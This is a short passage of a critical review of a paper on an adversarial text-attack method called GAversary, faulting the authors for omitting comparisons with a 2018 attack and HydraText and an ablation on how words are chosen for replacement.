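They didn't run the 2018 attack or HydraText either. The 2018 attack would have been easy to include, because they built GAversary in TextAttack, which already includes it. It would also have been the most informative comparison, since it also draws words at random and differs mainly in its weighting and its source of replacements. A comparison with HydraText would have tested whether treating the number of changes as an objective gives the same success with fewer altered words.

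Singh and colleagues didn't run the simpler experiment needed to test the claim that random choice avoids local optima. That experiment would keep GAversary's population, replacements and query budget, but draw words by deletion score instead of uniformly.
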